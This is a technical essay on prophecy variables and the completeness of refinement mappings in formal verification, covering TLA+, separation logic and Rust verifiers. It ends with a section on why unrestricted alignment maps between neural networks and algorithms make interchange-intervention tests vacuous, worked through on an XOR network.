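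Allowing every prediction means allowing wrong ones, including some that nothing could fulfil. Lamport and Merz give an extreme case, using the counter $x$ that rises by 1 at each step. They rewrite its step condition as the equivalent "$x$ rises by 1, or *false*", where *false* is an action that no step satisfies. Then they add a prophecy variable with two values, *go*, which predicts an increment, and *stop*, which predicts a *false* step.

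Once $p$ is *stop*, the counter can only stutter, because an increment would contradict the prediction and a *false* step is impossible. This adds no new behaviour, since the original specification already allowed the counter to halt at any point. All the runs that continue also remain possible, with *go* as the prediction at every step.

Suppose the original also requires the counter to keep rising forever. Every run in which $p$ becomes *stop* then violates the requirement and is excluded. The runs in which $p$ is always *go* remain, and with $p$ hidden they are exactly the runs of the original. Under the same requirement, the faulty history variable that could not exceed 3 left no behaviours, because it could not have taken any other value.

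The enlarged specification's state machine allows a first state in which $p$ is *stop*, but no behaviour that starts there can meet the requirement to keep rising. Abadi and Lamport call a specification machine closed if every finite run its state machine allows can be extended to a behaviour that satisfies the whole specification, so this one is not machine closed. System builders normally want machine closure, because without it a system could follow every rule about individual steps and still reach a point from which it can no longer satisfy the specification.

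Lamport and Merz agree that the counter's enlarged specification is "weird", but they consider this harmless because nobody will build what it describes. A specification is a condition that a complete behaviour either satisfies or does not, and a behaviour with a wrong prediction does not satisfy it. Lamport and Merz suggest that readers who find the equivalence hard to accept are thinking of a specification as a procedure that generates behaviours and might get stuck.

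### A queue whose order is not yet settled

Realistic proofs usually need many predictions. Lamport and Merz allow $p$ to hold them in a sequence, a set, or any other data structure. For example, if a system keeps a queue of unprocessed inputs and can discard the one at the front, $p$ can hold one prediction for each waiting input. The system makes each prediction when the input arrives and removes it when the input is processed or discarded. With the queue ⟨3, 2, 1, 4, 7⟩ and the predictions ⟨do, undo, undo, do, undo⟩, the mapping produces the queue ⟨3, 4⟩ for the higher-level system.

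A better-known case comes from the 1990 paper in which Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing introduced linearizability, a correctness condition for data that several threads use at once. It requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!* works through their example, a queue stored in an array. To add an item, a thread reserves the next free slot and then, in a separate step, writes the item into it. To remove one, a thread scans the array from the beginning and takes the first item it finds.

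Suppose one thread has reserved slot 0 for item A but has not written it, another has written B into slot 1, and a third has just begun a removal. If A arrives before the third thread looks at slot 0, the removal returns A. If not, it returns B. A refinement mapping has to say what the abstract queue contains at this moment, and each candidate can turn out to be wrong:

- ⟨B⟩ fails if the removal is going to return A, because A would have to join the queue ahead of B, and items join only at the back.
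- ⟨A, B⟩ fails if the removal returns B, because items leave only from the front.
- ⟨B, A⟩ fails if the removal returns A, for the same reason.

Herlihy and Wing solved this by mapping each state to a set of possible queues. A prophecy variable makes it possible to map each state to a single queue instead. Lamport and Merz first write an equivalent specification in which the waiting items are only partially ordered, which leaves open whether A or B comes first. Showing that the array implements this specification requires no prophecy variable. They then add a variable that predicts the order of removal and use it to map the partial order to an ordinary queue.

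In Surfing Complexity's version, which follows Lamport's book, each new item adds a prediction chosen from all possible values, and most predictions are wrong. A removal that would contradict the next prediction can't happen. In the worst case every thread gets stuck, but the run then ends in stuttering, so it is still legal for the original queue.

### The original rule and the need for finitely many choices

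Prophecy variables were originally history variables with time reversed. The history conditions in Abadi and Lamport's 1988 paper say that from any state of the enlarged system, whatever value the history variable has, the system can go forwards along any step the original allows. For prophecy variables, the corresponding condition says that it can go backwards. If we call the value of the prophecy variable in a state its label, the main conditions in the simplest version are these:

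1. An initial state remains initial with any of its labels.
2. Every step of the enlarged system is a step of the original, or a stuttering step, once we ignore the labels.
3. If the original allows a step from $s$ to $t$, then for every label $q$ of $t$ there is a label $p$ of $s$ such that the enlarged system allows the step from $(s, p)$ to $(t, q)$.
4. Every state has at least one label and only finitely many.

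Soundness is easy to show for a finite run. We can choose any label for the last state. By the third condition, the state before it has a suitable label, and so does the one before that, back to the first state, which is initial by the first condition. Time reversal fails for endless runs because, although every behaviour has a first state, these have no last state from which to begin the argument.

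Abadi and Lamport solve this problem with König's lemma, which says that a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with only finitely many branches, contains an infinite path. Every finite initial piece of an infinite run, such as its first ten or first hundred states, has a suitable labelling, but these labellings may conflict. The first state has only finitely many possible labels, so at least one of them must begin labellings of arbitrarily long pieces. Among the labellings that begin with that label, the same argument gives a label for the second state, then the third, and so on for the whole run.

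Their example shows what goes wrong without the fourth condition. It starts with a counter that rises by 1 at each step, may stop at any time and must stop at 9. An added label $y$ limits how many more steps the counter can take. $y$ falls by 1 at each step, and the counter can't move once $y$ reaches 0. When the counter is at 6, $y$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. All four conditions hold here, and the variable is sound.

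If we remove the limit, so that the counter may also rise forever, and let $y$ start as any natural number, the first three conditions still hold. A run that takes three steps and stops can have the labels 3, 2, 1, 0, and a run with a million steps can start at a million. But the endless run 0, 1, 2, 3, … has no labelling, because a $y$ that starts at $n$ reaches 0 after $n$ steps and cannot decrease further. König's lemma does not help here because the starting label $n$ works only for pieces with up to $n$ steps, so no single label works for pieces of every length.

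The enlarged counter always stops eventually, so a verifier who trusted $y$ would wrongly conclude that the original counter, which can run forever, always stops too. This error is harder to notice than the one with the coin. A coin that never lands tails is missing a one-step run, but the enlarged counter can still take any finite number of steps, so no test that examines only finite runs would reveal that the infinite run is missing.

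Allowing one more label, $\infty$, with $\infty - 1 = \infty$, repairs the example. The endless run then survives with $y = \infty$ throughout, so the false proof of termination fails. Each state still has infinitely many labels, so the finiteness condition is sufficient for soundness but not necessary. Abadi and Lamport considered replacing it with a weaker condition. One could require only that adding $y$ leave the visible behaviours unchanged, as it would if the original counter already had to stop eventually. But proving this would amount to proving the implementation claim for which the verifier wanted the variable.

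The newer rule permits an infinite $P$, such as the set of all integers, because its proof takes each prediction from the complete run and does not need König's lemma. The variable $p$ always predicts a single future step, and once that step has happened, the next prediction may be anything in $P$. The countdown does not fit this pattern, because each value of $y$ determines the next one, and together the values amount to a claim about the whole of the remaining run. Lamport and Merz use a prophecy constant to make such claims. They replaced the old rule because, although they found it elegant, finding the right variable was hard even in simple examples, and they never managed it in a realistic one.

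### Prophecy in program verifiers

For a long time, prophecy was used mostly in proofs about state machines. Many program verifiers instead use Hoare logic, whose statements have the form "if this condition holds before the code runs, that condition holds afterwards". Separation logic extends Hoare logic with ownership, so that a condition can also give a piece of code the exclusive right to use a resource such as a memory cell. *The Future is Ours* (Jung, Lepigre et al., 2020) gave the first account of prophecy in such a logic flexible enough for the standard difficult examples, including the Herlihy–Wing queue.

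The first example again uses coins, which here are small programs. An eager coin flips when it is created and stores the result. A lazy coin flips only when someone first reads it. A user can't tell the two apart, so both should meet the same specification, which says that creating a coin yields one with some fixed value $b$ and that every read returns $b$. But the lazy coin has no value until the first read, while the specification refers to $b$ from the moment of creation.

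The proof adds two ghost instructions to the program. The first creates a prophecy $p$ and gives the proof an assertion, $\mathrm{Proph}(p, v)$, for some unknown value $v$. The second resolves $p$ to an actual value $w$, which uses up the assertion and establishes that $v = w$. The lazy coin's prophecy is created with the coin and resolved to the result of the flip at the first read. The proof can therefore use $v$ as the coin's value from the beginning.

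Ownership supplies the soundness restriction. Whoever holds $\mathrm{Proph}(p, v)$ has the only right to resolve $p$, and resolving it destroys that right. If a program could resolve the same prophecy twice, first to *true* and then to *false*, one could prove that $v$ equals both and derive anything from the contradiction. Jung and colleagues prove soundness much as Lamport and Merz do. They take an actual execution and use the values to which it resolves each prophecy as the predictions. Their theorem concerns safety, meaning that nothing goes wrong at any point in an execution, so it is enough to consider finite executions. They also prove that erasing the ghost instructions is safe. *Abstract I/O Specification* (2019) states the requirement for its own prophecy instructions: if the program with them never gets stuck, neither does the program without them. This corresponds to AV2, since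 it carries a result about the enlarged program back to the original.

A flawed proof gave some reason to want a formal treatment of prophecy variables. In his 2008 thesis, Viktor Vafeiadis used them to verify a concurrent data structure. He cited Abadi and Lamport for the variables' soundness but did not build them into his logic. Jung and colleagues found a flaw in the part of the proof that used prophecy, and Vafeiadis confirmed it.

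The largest practical use of prophecy variables may now be in verifiers for the programming language Rust. Rust lets one part of a program borrow a value, which gives it temporary, exclusive permission to change that value. Following a tool called RustHorn, several verifiers represent a borrow as a pair of values, the current one and the one when the borrow ends. If $x$ is 0 and a function borrows it, the verifier immediately records that $x$ will equal some unknown $f$ after the borrow. If the function writes 1 and ends the borrow, the verifier adds the equation $f = 1$ and deduces that $x$ is 1, without following any pointers. *Prophecy-Based Automated Verification of Message-Passing Programs* (2026) lists Creusot, Verus and Thrust among the tools that use this technique, and extends it to threads that send each other messages.

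### Predictions that depend on themselves

This use of prophecy can go wrong in a new way. Suppose a borrowed value is *true* or *false*, $f$ is its predicted final value, and the last thing the borrower does is write "not $f$". When the borrow ends, the verifier adds the equation

$$f = \lnot f.$$

Neither value satisfies it, so no prediction is right for this run. The proof then doesn't cover the run, and the verifier can derive any statement about what follows. Ordinary code can't cause this, because a running program has no access to $f$. But ghost code can refer to predictions, and a program may borrow a ghost value and change it.

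Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026), in *VerusBelt*, encountered this "time-travel paradox" while giving Verus a mathematical foundation for general mutable borrows. They distinguish values that depend on a prophecy from values that do not, and restrict where the prophecy-dependent ones can be used. Verus' *Attributes* page explains the resulting rules to users: a value that may depend on the future is "prophetic" and must not influence the ghost state that the verifier tracks through the program. Writing "not $f$" into a borrowed ghost value is therefore an error.

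According to the same page, prophetic values may not appear in the clauses where programmers prove termination by naming a quantity that decreases with each repetition. The countdown example gives a reason to expect this rule, because a predicted number that kept falling made an endless run seem impossible.

Verus also has explicit prophecy variables like those of Jung and colleagues. According to *vstd/proph.rs* in its standard library, the value that resolves a prophecy must come from executable code and may have no ghost content. Comments in the file explain informally that this keeps the resolving values in any execution independent of the proof, so one can take them from the execution and use them as the predictions. If the resolving values could depend on the predictions, there might be no consistent way to choose the predictions.

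Ghost code can also reveal information about the future indirectly. Creusot's *Mutable borrows* page contains a short program in which the ghost code never reads a final value directly but compares two borrows. If a borrow consisted only of its current and final values, two borrows that both currently hold *true* would be equal exactly when their final values agreed. The program compares a new borrow with a copy of one whose final value is known to be *true*, then writes *false* if they are equal and *true* if they are not, which is "not $f$" again. Creusot prevents this by giving each borrow an identifier as a third component, so that the comparison no longer reveals the final value. The soundness proof for RustHornBelt, a formal model of this approach to borrows, likewise must show that dependencies between borrows never form a cycle, as *Place Capability Graphs* (2025) notes.

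Even without circular predictions, the usual rules can fail if a proof concerns probabilities. *Elton* (2026), which presents a logic for randomised programs, gives a three-instruction counterexample that creates a prophecy, draws a random bit, and resolves the prophecy to that bit. The logic lets a proof ignore an outcome of a random draw if it adds the probability of that outcome to its permitted error. If the predicted bit is $n$, the proof can therefore assume that the draw is not $n$ by adding ½ to its permitted error. Resolving the prophecy then establishes that the draw is $n$, which is a contradiction. From this, the proof can conclude that a false statement fails with probability at most ½, when it actually fails with probability 1.

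Each run of this program has a correct prediction, 0 if the bit is 0 and 1 if it is 1. That is enough for a claim about each run separately. But a probability concerns all the runs together, and the proof treats $n$ as one number fixed before the draw, which cannot be correct for both outcomes.

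## When a refinement mapping must exist, and how little that can mean

History variables record information about a system's past, prophecy variables predict its future, and stuttering variables add missing steps. In 1988 Abadi and Lamport proved that, under certain conditions, if one specification implements another, a verifier can always prove it with a refinement mapping after adding the right auxiliary variables. Later work removed almost all of the conditions. But the most general proof constructs the mapping from the fact that the implementation is correct, so someone who knows only that a mapping exists learns nothing about the lower-level system beyond its visible behaviour.

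### The completeness theorem

Let $S_1$ be the lower-level specification and $S_2$ the higher-level one, and suppose that $S_1$ implements $S_2$. According to the theorem, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to $S_1$ so that a refinement mapping to $S_2$ exists, provided that:

1. $S_1$ is machine closed, so every finite run of its state machine can continue in a way that satisfies the whole specification.
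2. $S_2$ has finite invisible nondeterminism. For any finite initial piece of visible behaviour, only finitely many sequences of internal values can accompany it, not counting stuttering.
3. $S_2$ is internally continuous. If $S_2$ forbids a complete behaviour, one can tell from its visible part, which may be infinite, together with some finite initial piece of the whole.

The coin with a predetermined result has finite invisible nondeterminism, because its hidden variable has only two possible values before the flip. A counter $x$ with a hidden countdown $y$ lacks this property if $y$ can start as any natural number, because $y$ could have infinitely many values when an observer has seen only that $x$ is 0.

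Internal continuity concerns requirements about what eventually happens. If $S_2$ has such a requirement, a refinement mapping must also take every behaviour of $S_1$ to one that meets it. Abadi and Lamport's example is a counter that may stop or run forever, with a hidden flag that never changes. The flag must be true if the counter eventually stops and false if it never does. $S_2$ therefore forbids a run in which the flag is true and the counter never stops. But the visible part of this run is legal, since the counter may run forever with a false flag. Every finite piece is also legal, since the counter could still stop later. Under condition 3 we can examine only the visible part and finite pieces, so we cannot detect the error, and this specification is not internally continuous.

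A plain counter without a flag allows the same visible behaviours as the counter with the flag, so it implements it. But no refinement mapping can prove this using the original kind of prophecy variable, which has only finitely many possible values in each state. Every run that stops must map to a run whose flag is true from the beginning. By an argument like König's lemma, the endless run can be assigned prophecy values so that each of its finite prefixes, with those values, also begins some run that stops. The mapping depends only on the current state, so it makes the flag true throughout the endless run, which $S_2$ forbids.

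The proof of the theorem uses both conditions on $S_2$. The history variable records the run so far. The prophecy variable holds a finite initial piece of some behaviour of $S_2$ that looks the same to an observer as that run, and the mapping returns the last state of the piece. Finite invisible nondeterminism leaves only finitely many pieces to choose from. As the run continues, the piece grows into an infinite sequence. Every initial part of this sequence begins some behaviour of $S_2$, but the whole sequence may not be a behaviour of $S_2$, as the flag example shows. Here the visible part of the sequence comes from a run of $S_1$ and is therefore legal, so internal continuity guarantees that the whole sequence is a behaviour of $S_2$.

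The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Any specification, even one that violates them, has a refinement mapping to itself, because the mapping can leave every state as it is. Abadi and Lamport also point out that one can make any specification internally continuous by permitting the complete behaviours that cause the violation, without changing what an observer can see. In the example, this means letting the flag have either value in any run, so the flag no longer carries any information.

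### Eternity variables and prophecy constants

The finiteness condition is awkward in practice. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2018) gives the example of a database in which the verifier needs to predict a transaction's sequence number. There are infinitely many possible numbers, and a specification should not limit how many transactions a database may process.

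He therefore proposed a different auxiliary variable, the eternity variable, which receives a value before the run starts and keeps it forever. A relation $R$ specifies which values are acceptable in which states, and the enlarged specification excludes any run in which the value is ever unacceptable. Adding the variable is sound if every behaviour $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of the original has a value that is acceptable all the way through:

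$$\exists m \;\; \forall i : R(s_i, m).$$

We can attach this $m$ to every state of the run, which proves the half of the soundness condition that forbids losing behaviours. We do not build the run from finite pieces, so we need neither König's lemma nor a limit on the number of possible values.

Hesselink used eternity variables to prove a completeness theorem that drops the assumptions of machine closure and finite invisible nondeterminism. The theorem also replaces internal continuity with a weaker requirement, preservation of quiescence, which means that wherever the lower-level system may stop for good, the higher-level one may stop at the corresponding point. An early version of the theorem lacked this requirement and was wrong. Hesselink noticed the mistake a few weeks before presenting the work at a 2002 conference, by which time the proceedings were already in print.

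Lamport and Merz get the same power from ordinary logic. A specification can contain constant parameters, whose values stay the same throughout a run, such as the number of processes in a system. They call such a parameter a prophecy constant when a verifier uses it to make a prediction. It needs no soundness theorem of its own because a standard rule of logic covers it. To prove that "there is an $n$ for which $F$ holds" implies $G$, it is enough to prove that $F$ implies $G$ for an arbitrary $n$.

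Their example, the counter with a countdown, violates finite invisible nondeterminism. $S_1$ has only the variable $x$, which starts at 0, rises by 1 at each step and eventually stops. $S_2$ adds the internal variable $y$, which starts as any natural number. Each step raises $x$ by 1 and lowers $y$ by 1, and no step is possible once $y$ is 0. Both specifications allow $x$ to rise any finite number of times and then stop, so they are equivalent. But $x$ alone does not determine $y$, so no refinement mapping from $S_1$ to $S_2$ exists without further information.

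Since every run of $S_1$ stops, every run has some number $n$ that $x$ never exceeds. Let $T(n)$ be $S_1$ with the added requirement that $x \le n$ at all times. Every behaviour of $S_1$ satisfies $T(n)$ for some $n$, so it is enough to show that $T(n)$ implements $S_2$ for an arbitrary $n$. The refinement mapping is

$$y = n - x.$$

At the start $x$ is 0, so $y$ is $n$, which is a natural number as $S_2$ requires. When $x$ rises by 1, $n - x$ falls by 1. $S_2$ allows this step only if $y$ is positive beforehand, and it is, because the new value $x + 1$ is at most $n$. For a run in which $x$ stops at 3, two possible predictions give these values:

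| State | $x$ | $y$ if $n = 3$ | $y$ if $n = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 and all later states | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Lamport and Merz describe $n$ as a prediction of the value at which $x$ stops, but any larger number works too. $S_2$ allows stuttering at any time, so $y$ may stop at 2.

If $S_1$ could also run forever, the proof would fail at its first step, because no $n$ is large enough for an endless run. The unsound countdown variable hid this problem, but here the verifier has to prove that every run has a bound.

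A prophecy constant that predicts whether the run will stop also solves the flag example, because the mapping can set the flag to the prediction. In the 2020 manuscript of their paper, Lamport and Merz explain that a prophecy constant amounts to an ordinary prophecy variable that predicts an action that never happens, so its value never has to change. In practice, they recommend prophecy variables for predicting which of several possibilities the system will choose, and prophecy constants for predicting what eventually happens.

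### The lookup proof

In the countdown example the constant is a single number, but a constant can be any mathematical object, including an entire behaviour. Lamport and Merz use this to prove that a suitable mapping always exists, adapting Hesselink's proof. They assume only that the language is expressive enough to define the variables and write the proof, as TLA+ is. Suppose again that $S_1$ implements $S_2$. The construction has four steps:

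1. Add a history variable $h$ that starts at 1 and rises by 1 at every step. It records the current position in the run.
2. Add a prophecy constant $\sigma$, whose value is a complete behaviour of $S_1$, and require the state at position $h$ to be $\sigma[h]$, the corresponding state of $\sigma$. This excludes no run, because for any run we can let $\sigma$ be the run itself.
3. For each $\sigma$, choose a behaviour $f(\sigma)$ of $S_2$ that looks the same to an observer. There must be one, because $S_1$ implements $S_2$.
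4. Map the state $\sigma[h]$ to the state at the matching position in $f(\sigma)$.

If the two behaviours advance step for step, the matching position is $h$. If $S_1$ takes more steps, we choose a version of $f(\sigma)$ that repeats some of its states. If $S_2$ takes more steps, as a clock with a hidden minute display does, we use a stuttering variable to add the missing steps to $S_1$. The mapping then computes the position in $f(\sigma)$ from $h$, the stuttering variable and the two behaviours.

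A run of $S_1$ that halts needs extra care, because if $h$ stopped rising, the mapping would get stuck partway through $f(\sigma)$, perhaps at a point where $S_2$ has to go on. Hesselink's condition about quiescence handles this case. Lamport and Merz instead add a variable whose only function is to change forever, so $h$ keeps rising even after the real system has halted.

The result meets every requirement for a refinement mapping. The external variables agree because we chose $f(\sigma)$ to look like $\sigma$. The first state maps to the first state of $f(\sigma)$, which is a behaviour of $S_2$, and each step maps to a step of $f(\sigma)$ or to no change. The whole run maps to $f(\sigma)$, apart from stuttering, so the mapped run also meets any requirement in $S_2$ about what eventually happens.

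In the averaging example, A lacks B's record of the inputs. Let $\sigma$ be a run of A that begins with the inputs 3 and −2, and let $f(\sigma)$ be the run of B with the same inputs and outputs. After the second output, $h$ is 5, so the mapping looks up the fifth state of $f(\sigma)$, where *seq* is ⟨3, −2⟩. If the inputs had arrived in the opposite order, $\sigma$ would be a different run, and the lookup would give ⟨−2, 3⟩.

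The earlier proof with a history variable also gave *seq* the right value, but the verifier had to show that A's sum always matched the total of the recorded inputs. The lookup proof involves no arithmetic, and its steps are legal because they come from a run of B. We know that B has a run with the same inputs and outputs only because we assumed that A implements B. That assumption is legitimate in a theorem about when mappings exist, but it makes the construction useless to a verifier who has yet to establish that A implements B.

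A prophecy variable can replace the constant. A history variable $j$ then stores the states reached so far, and a prophecy variable $p$ holds an infinite sequence of predicted future states. Each step must lead to the first state in $p$, and moves that state to the end of $j$. Together, $j$ followed by $p$ gives the same complete sequence $\sigma$ throughout the run. If $\sigma$ contains an impossible step, the system gets stuck there. The construction has already ensured that the original never halts, so such a run doesn't count as one of its behaviours, and the mapping is unconstrained on it.

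Abadi and Lamport described a similar construction in 1988, using the weaker, circular soundness condition they had considered for prophecy variables. Their theorem would then hold without either condition on $S_2$, because the enlarged state could contain a complete behaviour of $S_2$ and the mapping could return the state at the current position. They considered this "of little practical value" and didn't write a formal proof.

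### A "state-based veneer"

In their 2020 manuscript, Lamport and Merz write that the lookup proof "just places a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". A model checker would have to work with "impossibly complex" states, because each one contains an entire infinite run. They think this defeats the purpose of refinement mappings, which is to extend state-based reasoning to such systems. That reasoning relies on the principle that whether a program will behave correctly in the future depends on a property of its current state, not on how it got there. The lookup proof still needs all the reasoning about whole runs to choose $f(\sigma)$.

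The version published in 2022 is milder. Lamport and Merz call a completeness result important because it shows that a proof method has no inherent limitations. They direct the criticism at anyone who would imitate the construction in a real proof.

Hesselink had already defended eternity variables against a related objection, that his soundness condition quantifies over all behaviours when state-based methods are meant to avoid doing so. He replied that one could object to invariants on the same grounds, since they must hold in every reachable state. In practice, he kept reasoning about whole behaviours to a minimum by first adding a history variable that gradually reveals the right prediction.

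For example, suppose a counter climbs from 0 and repeatedly jumps back to 0 from unpredictable heights, while the higher-level specification fixes the height of each jump when the climb begins. A history variable lists the heights of past jumps, and an eternity variable holds an infinite list of all the heights. The only restriction is that the recorded list is always a prefix of the infinite one. Since the recorded list only grows, every run has a suitable infinite list. The mapping takes the height of the current climb from that list, and the rest of the proof deals with states and steps. Hesselink used the same method to verify a database interface, and a mechanical theorem prover checked the proof.

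This is a good reason to think eternity variables are useful, but it doesn't fix the problem with the lookup proof. Hesselink acknowledges that his completeness theorem uses a different kind of restriction, and that he can't guarantee a convenient state-based proof in every case.

### What the existence of a mapping establishes

The lookup proof shows that whenever $S_1$ implements $S_2$, some sound addition to $S_1$ makes a refinement mapping possible. The converse is the usual reason for adding such variables: a mapping from the enlarged specification proves that $S_1$ implements $S_2$. With no limit on auxiliary variables except soundness, we therefore have

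$$\text{a refinement mapping exists} \iff S_2 \text{ allows every visible behaviour of } S_1.$$

Hesselink proves a similar equivalence for simulations. A simulation is a relation between the states of two systems such that every run of the first has a matching run of the second, with related states at every position. He notes that the existence of a simulation "does not imply much", because adding pairs of states to a simulation always gives another simulation, and that "the smaller the simulation, the more information it carries". Relating every state of one system to every state of the other gives a simulation as long as the second system has any behaviour at all. To obtain an equivalence with implementation, he has to require that related states look the same to an observer. Even then, his proof relates all pairs of states that look alike, whatever their internal variables contain.

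The same is true of refinement mappings. The counter that eventually stops has no internal variables, and nothing in it counts down. It still has a mapping to the specification with a countdown, because the prophecy constant supplies the missing information. A has a mapping to B once we add a variable, although A does not store the order of its inputs. Any other program with the same visible behaviours would also pass the test, however strangely it computed its averages, so the test is vacuous among such programs.

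Without auxiliary variables, the test distinguishes A from B, because B has a mapping to A but A has none to B. This asymmetry reflects a real difference in what their states record, the kind that matters to a researcher studying the inside of a neural network. With unlimited auxiliary variables, the test no longer detects that difference.

A verifier loses nothing, because the internal variables of $S_2$ only serve to describe visible behaviour. The claim about visible behaviour can still be false. Suppose a faulty program outputs the largest integer received so far instead of the average. After the inputs 3 and −2 it outputs 3, where B requires ½. A sound auxiliary variable can't remove this run, and a refinement mapping can't change the output, so no mapping to B exists however many sound variables we add. If a verifier finds a mapping to B from A with sound auxiliary variables added,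 then A never outputs a wrong average.

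## Why an unrestricted alignment map always exists

With unlimited auxiliary variables, a refinement mapping shows only that the visible behaviour of two systems agrees. Alignment maps between networks and algorithms have a similar weakness if they can be any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved this in 2025 by constructing the map. For a small enough network, the important part of the map fits in a table.

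### The theorem

Theorem 1 concerns a relation that Sutter and colleagues call input-restricted distributed abstraction. An algorithm stands in this relation to a network if one can choose an alignment map $\varphi_\ell$ for each layer, a block of latent variables for each node of the algorithm, and a function that computes each node's value from its block.

The choices have to work under interventions, which means that for any input and any exchange of blocks, the values computed from the blocks must equal the values the algorithm's nodes take after the matching interventions. The input nodes must match the network's actual input, and the output node must match its most probable output, so there is freedom only in how the inner nodes are mapped.

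An intervention is "input-restricted" if any value it puts into a block arises on some input, either directly, as IIA requires, or after other input-restricted interventions.

According to the theorem, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, provided that:

1. **Countable inputs.** One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. **Injectivity.** In every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states, so the hidden state determines the input.
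3. **Reachable outputs.** For every layer and every possible output, there is some hidden state from which the remaining layers make that output strictly the most probable.
4. **Room.** Each node of the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's arrows, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. **Correctness.** The network gives the right output on every input.

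The paper's abstract states the result more boldly, saying that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm". *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, repeats the claim. This wording omits an important condition: the network and the algorithm must compute the same function.

No alignment map could remove this condition. When the base and the source are the same input, the exchange replaces each latent variable with the value it already has, and because $\varphi$ is invertible, the hidden state comes back unchanged. The network and the algorithm then both give their ordinary outputs, so if they disagree on an input, they also disagree after this intervention. A network that computes "exclusive or" therefore can't align perfectly with an algorithm for "and".

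Many algorithms still satisfy the condition. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that every task has infinitely many algorithms, because one can always add useless steps.

### A network with four inputs

The task $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Consider a network whose last hidden layer has two neurons, $a$ and $m$. Earlier layers compute the answer and store it in $a$. The neuron $m$ holds $2x_1 + x_2$, which is different for each of the four input combinations. The output layer ignores $m$ and gives 1 if $a$ is greater than ½ and 0 otherwise.

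The first algorithm we will fit to this layer stores $x_1$ in an inner node $v$ and then computes $v$ XOR $x_2$. It is a poor description of the layer, which already holds the finished answer and makes no further use of $x_1$. Linear maps give the verdict one would expect. If $v$ takes up both latent variables, an exchange simply produces the source's answer. If it takes up one, an exchange under a linear map changes $a$ by

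$$p\,(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}) + q\,(m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}),$$

where $p$ and $q$ depend on the map. With base 00 and source 11, $a$ becomes $3q$, and the algorithm requires the output 1, so $q$ must be positive. With base 01 and source 10, $a$ becomes $1 + q$, and the algorithm requires 0, so $q$ must be negative. No rotation or other invertible linear map can satisfy both.

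A non-linear map can. We number the four hidden states that occur on inputs and give state $n$ the code $(n, n)$:

| Input | Hidden state $(a, m)$ | Code $(z_1, z_2)$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| 11 | (0, 3) | (4, 4) | 0 |

Each latent variable on its own now identifies the whole input. We assign $z_1$ to the node $v$ and keep $z_2$ as the spare. The value of $v$ is 0 if $z_1$ is 1 or 2, and 1 if $z_1$ is 3 or 4.

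If the base is 01 and the source is 10, replacing $z_1$ changes the base's code from (2, 2) to (3, 2), which is not the code of any input. The algorithm takes $x_1 = 1$ from the source and $x_2 = 1$ from the base, so it outputs 0. We can choose which hidden state corresponds to (3, 2), and we choose (0, 32) because the output layer maps it to 0.

The same method works for all twelve mixed pairs. The pair $(i, j)$ goes to the hidden state in which $a$ is the algorithm's answer and $m$ is $10i + j$. These values of $m$ are all different, and none occurs on an ordinary input, so no two codes share a hidden state and the map is still invertible. The network now outputs what the algorithm predicts after each of the sixteen possible exchanges, so its IIA is 100%.

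Next we fit a different algorithm to the same network. This algorithm stores $x_1$ AND $x_2$ in its inner node, and outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and the stored value is 0. The table gives the outputs each algorithm requires, first for the one that stores $x_1$ and then for the one that stores $x_1$ AND $x_2$.

| | $z_2 = 1$ (base 00) | $z_2 = 2$ (base 01) | $z_2 = 3$ (base 10) | $z_2 = 4$ (base 11) |
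|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = 1$ (source 00) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $z_1 = 2$ (source 01) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $z_1 = 3$ (source 10) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| $z_1 = 4$ (source 11) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The algorithms disagree on seven mixed pairs. To switch from one algorithm to the other, we keep all the codes and change the value of $a$ in the hidden states assigned to those seven pairs. The network stays the same, and the two maps agree on every hidden state that an input produces.

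The network's ordinary answers fix the four diagonal entries, where source and base coincide. Each of the other twelve can be 0 or 1, which gives 4,096 possible tables, and a suitable map exists for every one. Each table also corresponds to an algorithm that stores the whole input in its inner node and then looks up the output. The table therefore tests only whether the network computes XOR, and it does so through the diagonal entries. This makes it less surprising that experimenters have reached high IIA with networks that cannot do their task.

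So far we have matched only sixteen hidden states with sixteen latent vectors. We can pair off the remaining points of the plane in any way that leaves none out. Because we matched only finitely many points, we can even make the whole map smooth, so requiring smoothness would not rule it out.

### The general construction

The proof for larger networks follows the same plan. For a layer to which we have assigned some of the algorithm's nodes, the steps are:

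1. List the visited hidden states, which are those that arise on some input, possibly after interventions in earlier layers. The list is countable because the inputs are.
2. Give each visited state a code in which every coordinate on its own identifies the state. There are enough real numbers to do this for any countable list.
3. Compute each node's value from its coordinate. The coordinate identifies the state, and the state determines the input and any earlier interventions, so one can run the algorithm up to that node.
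4. List the mixed codes that exchanges can create, which are also countable. Each contains enough information to work out the algorithm's output after the exchange.
5. Send each mixed code to its own unvisited hidden state, chosen so that the remaining layers give that output.
6. Pair off all the points that remain.

Step 5 needs many suitable hidden states, but the third assumption guarantees only one for each output. At that state, the required output ranks strictly above the others. Because the network is continuous, the output still ranks above them throughout a small ball around the state. The ball contains uncountably many points, so plenty remain after we exclude the visited states and those already in use.

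For step 6, Sutter and colleagues give a procedure that follows a chain of points until it reaches a free one. With infinitely many codes, the chain might never end. A counting argument avoids this problem because removing a countable set from each side leaves equally many points on both, so some pairing exists.

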